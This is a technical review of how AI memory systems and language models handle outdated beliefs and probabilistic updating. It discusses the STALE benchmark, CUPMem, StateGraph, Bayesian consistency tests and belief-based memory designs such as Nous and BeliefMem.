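- A direct question: "Does Anna still cycle to work?"
- A question with a false premise: "Since Anna cycles to work every day, can you suggest a more scenic route?"
- A practical request from Anna herself: "I have an early shift tomorrow. What's the best way to get to the hospital?"

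Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers with access to the old fact, the new one and the reason they conflict. An answer to the direct question passes if it indicates that the old belief may no longer hold. An answer to the false-premise question must challenge the premise or acknowledge the new situation. Practical advice must fit the new situation, and vague advice fails.

People also graded 240 of the answers and agreed with the model on 95.8% of them. The model accepted only 2 of the 133 answers that people rejected. But it rejected 7 of the 42 pieces of practical advice that people accepted, so the benchmark's scores for practical help are probably a little too low.

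### Results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for selected systems. The last five rows are memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini. CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own design.

| System | Direct, Type I | Direct, Type II | False premise, Type I | False premise, Type II | Practical, Type I | Practical, Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
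| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
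| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Models often detected that a belief was outdated but still acted on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of Type I changes when asked directly, but gave an acceptable answer to only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-27B were 76% and 4%. Nearly every system did worse on Type II than on Type I.

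The false-premise questions are somewhat artificial. If Anna herself asked for a more scenic cycling route, her request would be good evidence that her knee had healed. STALE avoids this problem by wording the questions in the third person, as if someone who had missed the news were asking, but a personal assistant rarely gets questions from such a person.

Of the existing memory systems, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without one. But the plain model had an advantage. The full history did not fit in its context window, so the researchers removed some unrelated conversations and always kept the two that mattered, while the memory systems had to find the evidence in the whole history. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model by 2026 standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how the same systems would do with a better model.

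### Retrieved but not used

Chao and colleagues checked whether LightMem's errors came from failing to retrieve the new evidence. It retrieves 20 memories for each question, and for direct and false-premise questions these included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. Even in those cases, LightMem got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise questions wrong.

The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. At that point it looks up the three most similar existing memories, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The store then kept both the old and new facts, with nothing to show which was current.

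In one scenario, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in Austin. When asked directly, LightMem answered that the user had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

Better ranking alone would not fix this. In searches for practical requests, which do not mention the old fact, the old evidence came first only 25.5% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the other questions. Yet LightMem failed 79% of the practical requests for which it had retrieved the new evidence.

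Plain models also seem not to compare the two facts until someone asks. Chao and colleagues measured *attention* in two Qwen models, meaning how much a model draws on each earlier part of a text while processing a later part. The models drew on both key conversations when processing the question, but when processing the newer conversation, they drew on the older one hardly more than on an unrelated conversation next to it. This is only weak evidence about why models fail, because the researchers examined at most 20 scenarios per group and did not test what happens when attention changes.

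### CUPMem: revising old memories when news arrives

CUPMem makes the comparison as soon as a new conversation arrives. For Anna's knee, it would work like this:

1. A model extracts facts about her current situation and files each one in a fixed set of slots. The injury goes under health and mobility.
2. The program compares the injury with what is already in that slot, and adds to, refines or replaces it.
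3. A model predicts which other areas of her life the change could affect. An injured knee could affect transport, so the program collects the old memories filed there, including the cycling record. It also collects a few candidates from elsewhere in the store.
4. A model decides whether to keep each of these memories, replace it or mark it as stale. If the old value is no longer safe to use but the new one is unclear, the program marks the current value as unknown. That would suit Anna's commute, because the injury does not reveal whether she now takes the bus.
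5. When a question arrives, the program works out what the question assumes and checks it against these marks. It bases the answer on current memories and treats stale ones as history.

The check at question time is necessary because a store can mark a fact as invalid and still return it. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found that Graphiti, the software behind Zep, does this because its default search ignores the marks.

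CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did best on direct and false-premise questions, which name the belief that needs checking. On requests for practical help, it scored only 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A request for the best way to get to work does not mention cycling, so the program has to identify which facts the answer depends on.

A stronger model may solve much of this problem. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II scenarios, which they adapted so that an agent leaves a team and returns after the situation has changed. CUPMem got 75% of the practical requests right and scored 80.6% overall, but it used about 2 million tokens per scenario. Their own system, which checks old records only when the agent returns, scored 58.9% with a quarter of the tokens.

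The fixed slots also limit CUPMem to the kinds of facts its designers had in mind. Chao and colleagues designed the slots without using the benchmark's scenarios, but both cover many of the same everyday subjects, including homes, commutes and the weather. In *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) tested CUPMem on four sets of questions about medical records. CUPMem came last of eight memory systems on all four when GPT-5 wrote the answers. One likely reason is that CUPMem normally expects a single value for someone's current state of health, but many patients have several conditions at once.

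Haghifam and colleagues' own system links memories by medical relations, such as a drug and the monitoring it requires. If a patient stops taking the drug, the system can follow the link and recheck the monitoring plan, even if the two records share few words.

### Checking the answer before sending it

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 39.5% overall, and on practical requests it scored 63.5% for Type I and 49% for Type II. These scores can't be compared fairly with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because Claude read only about 5,700 tokens of retrieved text instead of the full history, and the search found both the old and the new evidence in only 58% of cases.

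Sun and He then added a check of the draft answer. The obvious method is to list the claims in the draft and compare each one with the memory. With this method, GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption for 88% of direct questions and every false-premise question, but for only 38% of practical requests, because practical advice often leaves the assumption unstated. If an assistant tells Anna to allow twenty minutes and take a rain jacket, it has assumed that she cycles and lives near the hospital, but the advice contains no claim about either.

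Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each change. For each proposed change, a model must quote the old and the new evidence. Ordinary code then confirms that both quotations come from the memory and that the new one is later. A model rewrites the draft if necessary.

This raised the score to 73.6%, with 80.5% and 75.5% on practical requests. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the list of changes, scored 69.2%. Most of the improvement over 39.5% therefore came from checking the draft at all, and about four points came from listing the changes. The result doesn't seem to depend on which model grades it, since a GPT-5.5 judge and STALE's Gemini judge gave StateAuditor almost identical scores. However, Sun and He developed the final version after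 working with the whole benchmark, and it did not improve scores on a harder set of 120 new scenarios.

Checking for outdated assumptions can also make good answers worse. On 72 LongMemEval questions, an earlier version of StateAuditor lowered accuracy from 86% to 72%. The final version rarely declared a valid fact outdated, but it rewrote 80% of answers in cases without conflict, mostly to add a question asking the user for confirmation. Restricting it to clear corrections reduced the rewrite rate to 3%, and it still scored 72.3% on STALE. This seems a much better compromise for an assistant people use every day.

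Other tests also show that recent models can notice a conflict without handling it well. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models often pointed out that a user's memories conflicted, but did not ask the question that would have changed their recommendation.

Scores depend heavily on the model. In Xiong and colleagues' version of the Type II scenarios, three simpler memory designs scored 62% to 70% with Gemini 3 Flash but 22% to 30% with models from Qwen and DeepSeek. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so the best achievable scores may be considerably higher.

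### Following a chain of consequences

One change can cause a series of others. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (November 2026) gives the example of a parcel addressed to 12 Elm Street. The courier's label uses that address, the Thursday delivery estimate depends on the label, and an email promising Thursday is waiting to go out. When the customer corrects the address, the label, estimate and email all become wrong, although the correction mentions none of them. The record that the parcel includes a handwritten gift note stays valid.

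The paper's system, StateGraph, stores links between beliefs so that it can follow such a chain. It tests each possible link by asking a model whether one belief would still hold if the other were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. In Anna's case, the answers might be:

- Without a home in Leeds, there would be no reason to believe that she cycles to the hospital there. This is a *strict* link, and her move makes the belief stale.
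- She might or might not still go to Leeds United's home games. This is a *weak* link, and her move makes the belief uncertain.
- She would still be a nurse, so there is no link.

StateGraph also checks for independent support before dropping a belief. If Anna had mentioned that she now keeps a bicycle at Leeds station for the last two miles to the hospital, StateGraph would keep the belief that she cycles there, despite her move.

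The researchers tested this on 50 cases of their own. The table gives the F1 score for finding the beliefs that a change indirectly invalidates, by the number of steps in the chain. The last column shows how often a system dropped beliefs it should have kept.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | Wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2% |
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 12.1% |
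| CUPMem, rebuilt for this test | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% |
| StateGraph without testing the links | 75.6 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 19.0% |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% |

StateGraph's advantage grows with the length of the chain, though only ten cases have three or more steps. It used about a seventh as many tokens as CUPMem. Without the step that tests the links, the system dropped almost four times as many valid beliefs. The team that designed StateGraph also designed the benchmark. The researchers did not record how many times they ran each system, and they left out their results on whether agents took the right action.

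On STALE, where each scenario contains a single change, StateGraph scored 52.0% and the rebuilt CUPMem 51.7%. Zep, Mem0 and A-Mem, using the same model (DeepSeek-v4-Flash), scored 3% to 6%. These results are good evidence that searching for affected memories when new information arrives works better than ordinary storage, but not that explicit links improve on CUPMem's search when the chain is short. The rebuilt CUPMem also scored well below the original's 68.0%, perhaps because the model, code or scoring method differed.

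### When the old belief is only doubtful

STALE's histories differ from a real archive in ways that could make the test too hard or too easy. After a real move, Anna would probably mention her new neighbours, a different supermarket and the journey to work. The benchmark's filter removes any conversation that continues the story, so a model has to infer the change from a single message, which is probably harder than the task a real assistant would face. On the other hand, each history contains only one important change, and the unrelated conversations were not written for the same invented person, which could make the test easier. Chao and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications.

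Every scenario also contains a conflict, so the correct answer to the direct question is always that the old belief is or may be out of date. A system that treated every memory as possibly outdated would get full marks on these questions but be useless as an assistant. High scores on STALE therefore mean little without a test on facts that have not changed, such as the one Sun and He ran.

The most serious doubt is whether the answer key is correct. In one of Chao and colleagues' Type II examples, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The user may have moved to the desert, but could also be there on holiday. The formal definition requires the new fact to rule out the old belief, but finding the scorpion doesn't rule out that the user still lives in Portland.

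Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, relabelled 179 of STALE's pairs, counting a change as established only if the new message proves it without unstated assumptions. Just 72 met this standard.

| Type | Pairs | Change established |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | 89 | 59 |
| Type II | 90 | 13 |

The Type II figure is low partly by definition, because Chen and Le's standard requires both messages to concern the same attribute. The Type I figure is more troubling for the benchmark, because a third of those pairs also failed to meet the standard. The new labels are uncertain too. Three language models did most of the labelling and often disagreed, and one author checked 20 further labels at random and overturned five.

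STALE's grading reduces the problem for direct questions, because an answer passes if it recognises that the old belief may no longer hold. The risk is greater for a program that retires old records based on the benchmark's labels. Chen and Le tested Jev, a model built for fast decisions, in this role. It retired 93% of the beliefs whose change was established, but also 39% of those whose change was only suggested.

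STALE recommends keeping a belief in doubtful cases and attaching the new message to it as pending evidence. This would work well for an assistant planning Anna's journey to work. She injured her knee in 2023, and it may well have healed by 2026, so the assistant can ask her. An agent that fills in a survey in her place can't ask. It needs an estimate of how likely she is to still be cycling, which a label of "current" or "stale" does not provide.

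## Do beliefs move by the right amount? Tests against probability theory

Probability theory determines how much an agent should change its estimate of the chance that Anna still cycles to work when new evidence arrives. Several experiments have measured how much language models change their estimates. Few of these experiments used an archive, so applying them to dated memories takes some extra arithmetic.

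### Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that Anna still cycles. A colleague then looks in the hospital's bicycle shed. If she still cycles, there is an 80% chance that her bicycle is there. If she has stopped, there is a 20% chance, because she may never have taken it home. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

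The denominator is the total probability of finding the bicycle, whether or not she still cycles: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. If the bicycle is there, the probability that she still cycles rises to 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63. If it is missing, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10.

The rule is simpler in odds. The agent starts with odds of 3 to 7 that Anna cycles. Finding the bicycle is four times as likely if she cycles as if she doesn't, so the odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63 as before. The factor of four is called the *likelihood ratio*, and it alone determines how far the odds should move.

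### The martingale test

Before the colleague looks, the agent can work out what it might believe afterwards. It has a 38% chance of ending at 0.63 and a 62% chance of ending at 0.10. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, the same as its starting belief.

Whatever the evidence, an agent's expected belief after seeing it should equal its belief beforehand, the prior. Multiplying the probability of a finding by the belief it would produce gives the probability that the finding occurs *and* the claim is true. Adding these products over all possible findings gives the probability that the claim is true, which is the prior. An agent that expects its estimate to rise should therefore have raised it already. A sequence of estimates in which the expected next estimate always equals the current one is called a *martingale*.

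This leads to a test that does not require knowing the truth. The test compares an agent's estimates on many questions before and after it considers more information. The first estimate should not predict the direction of the change.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of good reasoning, since an agent that never changes its mind passes perfectly. Failing them can result from poor initial estimates as well as from poor updating. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time. As the outcomes become known, those estimates will fall on average, even if the forecaster applies Bayes' rule correctly to every piece of news.

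### Reasoning that strengthens the first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to language models with a regression:

change in belief = constant + M × first belief + error

A positive Martingale Score (M) means that beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*. For example, if M is 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.50 apart end up 0.55 apart on average.

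They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. Some prompts told the models to think critically, some told them to argue only for their existing belief, and some did neither. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

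With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. Debate did better on forecasts, where none of its scores differed significantly from zero.

Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50%. He and colleagues did not establish a similar link for the decisions on papers.

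The three negative scores cast some doubt on the measure, because they all came from prompts that told a model to argue only for its existing belief about a paper, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The use of GPT-4o as a judge is another weakness. It was told to give its own probability after reading each step, so the score partly reflects how far another model's argument persuaded it. Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the score below zero.

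The experiment is good evidence that these models tended to become more confident in their first opinion as they reasoned. It is weaker evidence of how a model would respond to a new record about Anna, because the models received no outside evidence while they were reasoning.

### The right direction, but too small a step

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to new evidence. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the model assigns probabilities to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The researchers added the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and measured how the odds between the two authors changed. Separately, they measured how probable the model found that sentence coming from a fan of each author. Bayes' rule says the odds should be multiplied by the ratio of those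 two probabilities.

They made 6,460 such comparisons per model, in ten categories, and correlated the logarithms of the actual and required changes. The table shows the smallest and largest models they list from three of the five families. A model that changes its odds by the full required amount has a slope of 1.

| Model family | Parameters | Correlation | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
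| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size across all models. But every model changed its odds too little. With a slope of 0.48, finding Anna's bicycle would raise the estimate from 0.30 to only about 0.46, instead of 0.63. Edwards found the same kind of error in people.

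The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to how much less probable the evidence sentences are than the names, and noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. They tested only pre-trained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the slope may be quite different for the assistants people now use. The test also compares each model with its own likelihoods, so a model with badly mistaken ideas about Austen's readers could get a perfect score.

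### Opinions that shift with the prompt

Although small models may respond too weakly to a sentence of evidence, larger ones can respond strongly to a long text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same question before and after they completed a task that filled the context window.

In one set of tasks, two models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, either as a debate or with one trying to persuade the other. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them online, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. To measure behaviour, the researchers also gave the model a task in which each available tool implied a position. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

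| Model | Debate, stated belief | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated belief | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Persuading GPT-5 with relevant information changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs. Online research usually changed stated beliefs less than reading did, possibly because the research agent kept only short excerpts. In debates, Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated beliefs, while the opposite was true of GPT-5.

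A good argument should change some minds, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error, and the experiment has no standard for how much change each text warranted. But another test suggests that the models were not just learning relevant facts. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. In this smaller test, 90% of Grok 4's answers changed after it read the conservative texts, both when the texts were complete and when the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. The rest of a political book still reveals its political leaning, so the model may have been adopting the general outlook of whatever it had read.

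This matters for an agent with an archive, because retrieval keeps adding text to the prompt. If Anna's archive contains many messages from a politically active friend, a simulated Anna could move towards the friend's views on subjects neither of them has mentioned.

A model's beliefs can drift without any new material. In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Some of the changes after a long task could therefore come from repeated questioning, so a study of belief change needs a control in which the model answers twice with nothing relevant in between.

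Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They put a few of the model's independent answers in the prompt, and they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. But a stable belief is not necessarily a good one. On one set of common-sense questions, estimates from long runs of answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Adding five independent answers restored accuracy to 78% but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13 to 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning combined with the five answers reduced the gap to 7 points.

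### The same estimate with different weight behind it

The Kalman rule gives an old estimate more weight the more certain it is. Suppose Anna's archive contains 64 journeys to work, 48 of them by bicycle, and three agents all estimate the share of journeys by bicycle at 0.75. Anna then makes 16 more journeys, only four of them by bicycle. An agent that counts every journey equally lowers its estimate to 52/80 = 0.65. An agent that treats the old estimate as worth only nine journeys drops to 0.43, and one that treats it as worth 151 drops to 0.70.

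In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues measured this weight with coin tosses. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 tosses or only the counts of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin's bias. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and worked out how many tosses' worth of weight each model had given the old evidence.

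The correct answer is 64 tosses. Models treated the record as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as worth 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a model gave the same initial estimate from the record and the summary, the new tosses usually moved the two estimates by different amounts. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record, while in another model the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far.

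Reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, they gave the old evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether it came as a summary or a record. The commercial models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 with both forms, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the record.

Li and colleagues' result suggests that an archived summary should include the number of observations behind it, and that the model should calculate with that number before answering, although they did not test retrieval. The archive should also record the dates of Anna's journeys. Every toss of a coin deserves equal weight because the coin's bias never changes, but if the 16 new journeys all followed Anna's knee injury, they should count for much more than the old ones.

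### One event, two records

An archive can also lead an agent to give too much weight to a single event. Suppose the colleague's message about the bicycle shed enters the archive, and the program later writes a summary saying that Anna appears to cycle to work. A search may return both, as it can in Generative Agents. An agent that treats them as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four for each one. This raises the odds from 3:7 to 48:7, and the probability becomes 0.87 instead of 0.63.

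The summary only repeats the message, so it should not change the estimate. Reflections in Generative Agents already link to the records they are based on, and a search could use such links to return either the summary or the message, but not both, or to label the summary as a repetition. Dates alone are not enough, because the summary may be weeks newer than the message and so look like new evidence.

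Retrieval can also make an agent contradict itself. If the agent is asked whether Anna cycles to work, it may retrieve the 2019 record of her starting to cycle and give a probability of 70%. If it is asked whether she has given up cycling to work, it may retrieve the knee injury and give a probability of 60%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, not 130%. Each answer could be a correct use of Bayes' rule on the records in the prompt, but they conflict because the agent used different records for each question.

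A developer can avoid this by retrieving one set of records for the whole subject and answering related questions from it. The search still needs careful wording, because a search for "Anna cycles to work" will tend to favour records that support the claim, and someone who has stopped cycling rarely writes that they didn't cycle that day.

A language model might handle such prompts better or worse than these arithmetic examples suggest. Experimenters could test this by adding a summary of a record already in the prompt and checking whether the model's estimate changes.

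### How facts age

Many archives rank recent records higher, but a recency score is not the probability that a fact still holds. If Anna has a 15% chance of leaving her job in any year, a four-year-old record of the job has a probability of 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52 of still being correct. A record of her birthplace doesn't become less likely to be correct as it gets older. The table compares some invented rates at which facts change with the decay that LifeMem applies to every record in its ranking.

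| Fact, recorded four years ago | Chance of ending each year | Probability that it still holds | LifeMem's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Marriage | 2% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Job | 15% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Rented flat | 30% | 0.24 | 0.66 |

LifeMem uses its multiplier only to choose records, so the mismatch is not a design mistake. It would become one if an agent took a low score to mean that a fact is probably false, or a high score to mean that it is probably true.

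Survey panels could supply realistic rates, because they record how long people stay in their jobs, homes and marriages. A constant rate is still a simplification. People often leave a job in the first year or two, so someone who has stayed for ten years probably has less than a 15% chance of leaving in the next year.

Silence is also evidence when the agent would probably have heard about a change. Suppose that, before silence is considered, the probability that Anna still has the same job after four years is 0.52. She talks to her assistant every week, and there is an 80% chance that she would have mentioned a new job. If she hasn't mentioned one, the probability that she still has the old job rises to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.2), or about 0.84. For a survey respondent who has not been interviewed since, the estimate stays at 0.52 because there has been no chance to report a change. The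 agent therefore needs to know when it last had a chance to learn of a change, as well as when the fact entered the archive.

### Nous: probabilities in place of records

Some recent memory systems store probabilities directly. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, which stores the possible values of each of a person's attributes, with a probability for each value. For example, it might store Anna's home as Bristol with probability 0.87, Leeds with 0.08 and unknown with 0.05. When a message mentions a value, Nous updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It logs every change with a date, the old and new probabilities, and the text that caused it.

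To test whether this helps, Singh replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the latest value. The update made no clear difference on 385 questions from LoCoMo. Bayesian updating scored 36.8 and the latest-value rule 36.3 on a strict measure of word overlap, but the latest-value rule scored higher, at 72.5 against 69.6, when a language model graded the answers.

Singh explains that LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting evidence of varying reliability, so Bayes' rule has little to resolve. Nous also assumes by default that a statement is 99% reliable, which makes Bayesian updating usually agree with the rule that the latest value wins. For example, if Bristol has a probability of 0.05 and Leeds 0.95, one mention of Bristol raises Bristol's probability to 0.84.

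On this test, the simpler feature of keeping an attribute's history improved the score more than calculating probabilities from that history. Nous normally shows the answering model each attribute's earlier values as well as its most probable one. Without the earlier values, the graded score fell to 66.6, mainly because some questions ask for everything a person has done.

The update became useful when Nous received information about reliability. Singh had a language model rate each statement by its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "I think", and tested this on 60 short invented histories. In the four types of history where confident statements were usually true, Nous gave the correct current value every time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements in order. In a fifth type, where the confident statements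 were false, Nous got every question wrong, while keeping the latest value scored 42%. The test shows that the mechanism works when confident statements are usually true, but it doesn't measure how often they are in real conversations.

Confident wording is also easy to fake. False statements deliberately written to sound authoritative got an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability at that of its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a source with a reliability of 0.2 could not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. But the cap also blocked true corrections from unreliable sources, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when the correct information came from a source rated 0.3. This follows from the formula when there are two possible values, because a source that is right less than half the time then counts as evidence *against* whatever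 it reports, and repetition strengthens that evidence.

Nous also has an ageing rule. Without new evidence, its probabilities gradually become equal, at a rate the developer can set for each attribute. How far a probability falls depends on how many values are listed. If Nous retains 85% of its certainty each year, a job that was certain four years ago has a probability of 0.76 when one alternative is listed and 0.57 when nine are. LoCoMo never triggers this rule, so there is no evidence yet on whether it improves answers.

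### BeliefMem: keeping rival conclusions visible

An agent that stores "API X failed" after a temporary fault may never try the API again, and so never learn that it works. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, designed BeliefMem to prevent such errors by keeping several possible conclusions, each with its own score. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the program combines the two numbers with a rule called *noisy-OR*:

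new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

Two pieces of evidence, each with a strength of 0.7, give a score of 0.91, and a third raises it to 0.97. This makes sense if each is an independent reason to believe the conclusion. If all three are copies of one message, the program has counted that message three times. The rule also can't lower a score, however weak the support.

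Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, and the settings confirm this. A new conclusion enters the store with a score of at least 0.7, even if the model considered it unlikely. When a message supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, whether it had been at 0.70 or 0.99. Under Bayes' rule, a fall from 0.99 to 0.25 would require evidence about 300 times more likely if the conclusion were false than if it were true. The newer of two conflicting conclusions therefore always ranks first, as it does under the latest-value rule, but the agent can still see the other one. Age affects only which records the search returns, not their scores.

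On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem averaged 42.4 on word overlap, compared with 35.2 for Mem0 in the same tests and 41.0 in Mem0's own published results. Replacing BeliefMem's scored conclusions with ordinary records lowered its average to 22.6. Mem0 also stores ordinary records but scored much higher, so the replacement may have removed more than BeliefMem's probabilities.

The results from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, fit the design's purpose better. BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a memory that kept no alternatives. Keeping doubtful alternatives is useful in a game because the agent can try an action again and see what happens.

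### What a probability in memory refers to

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, which estimates the probability that a stored lesson will help with the current task, rather than the probability that it is true. BEAM represents this estimate with a beta distribution, which also shows how much evidence there is. Starting from complete ignorance, one success in one attempt gives an average of 0.67 with wide uncertainty, while 97 successes in 100 attempts give 0.96 with little uncertainty. This helps in choosing between lessons, but it would not help with Anna's address, because an old address can be useful for answering a question about 2020 and still be wrong today.

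An agent can also allow for uncertainty without using numbers. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) describes a program that keeps ambiguous new behaviour in a separate buffer until later events show what it meant. The paper's data on book ratings show why waiting can be sensible. When readers gave a low rating to a book in a genre they usually rated highly, 64% gave that genre a high rating again within their next ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. One low rating should therefore reduce the estimated probability that a reader will soon rate the genre highly again by only about 14 percentage points. Long, dated histories of many people can supply such figures, but one person's archive is usually too short.
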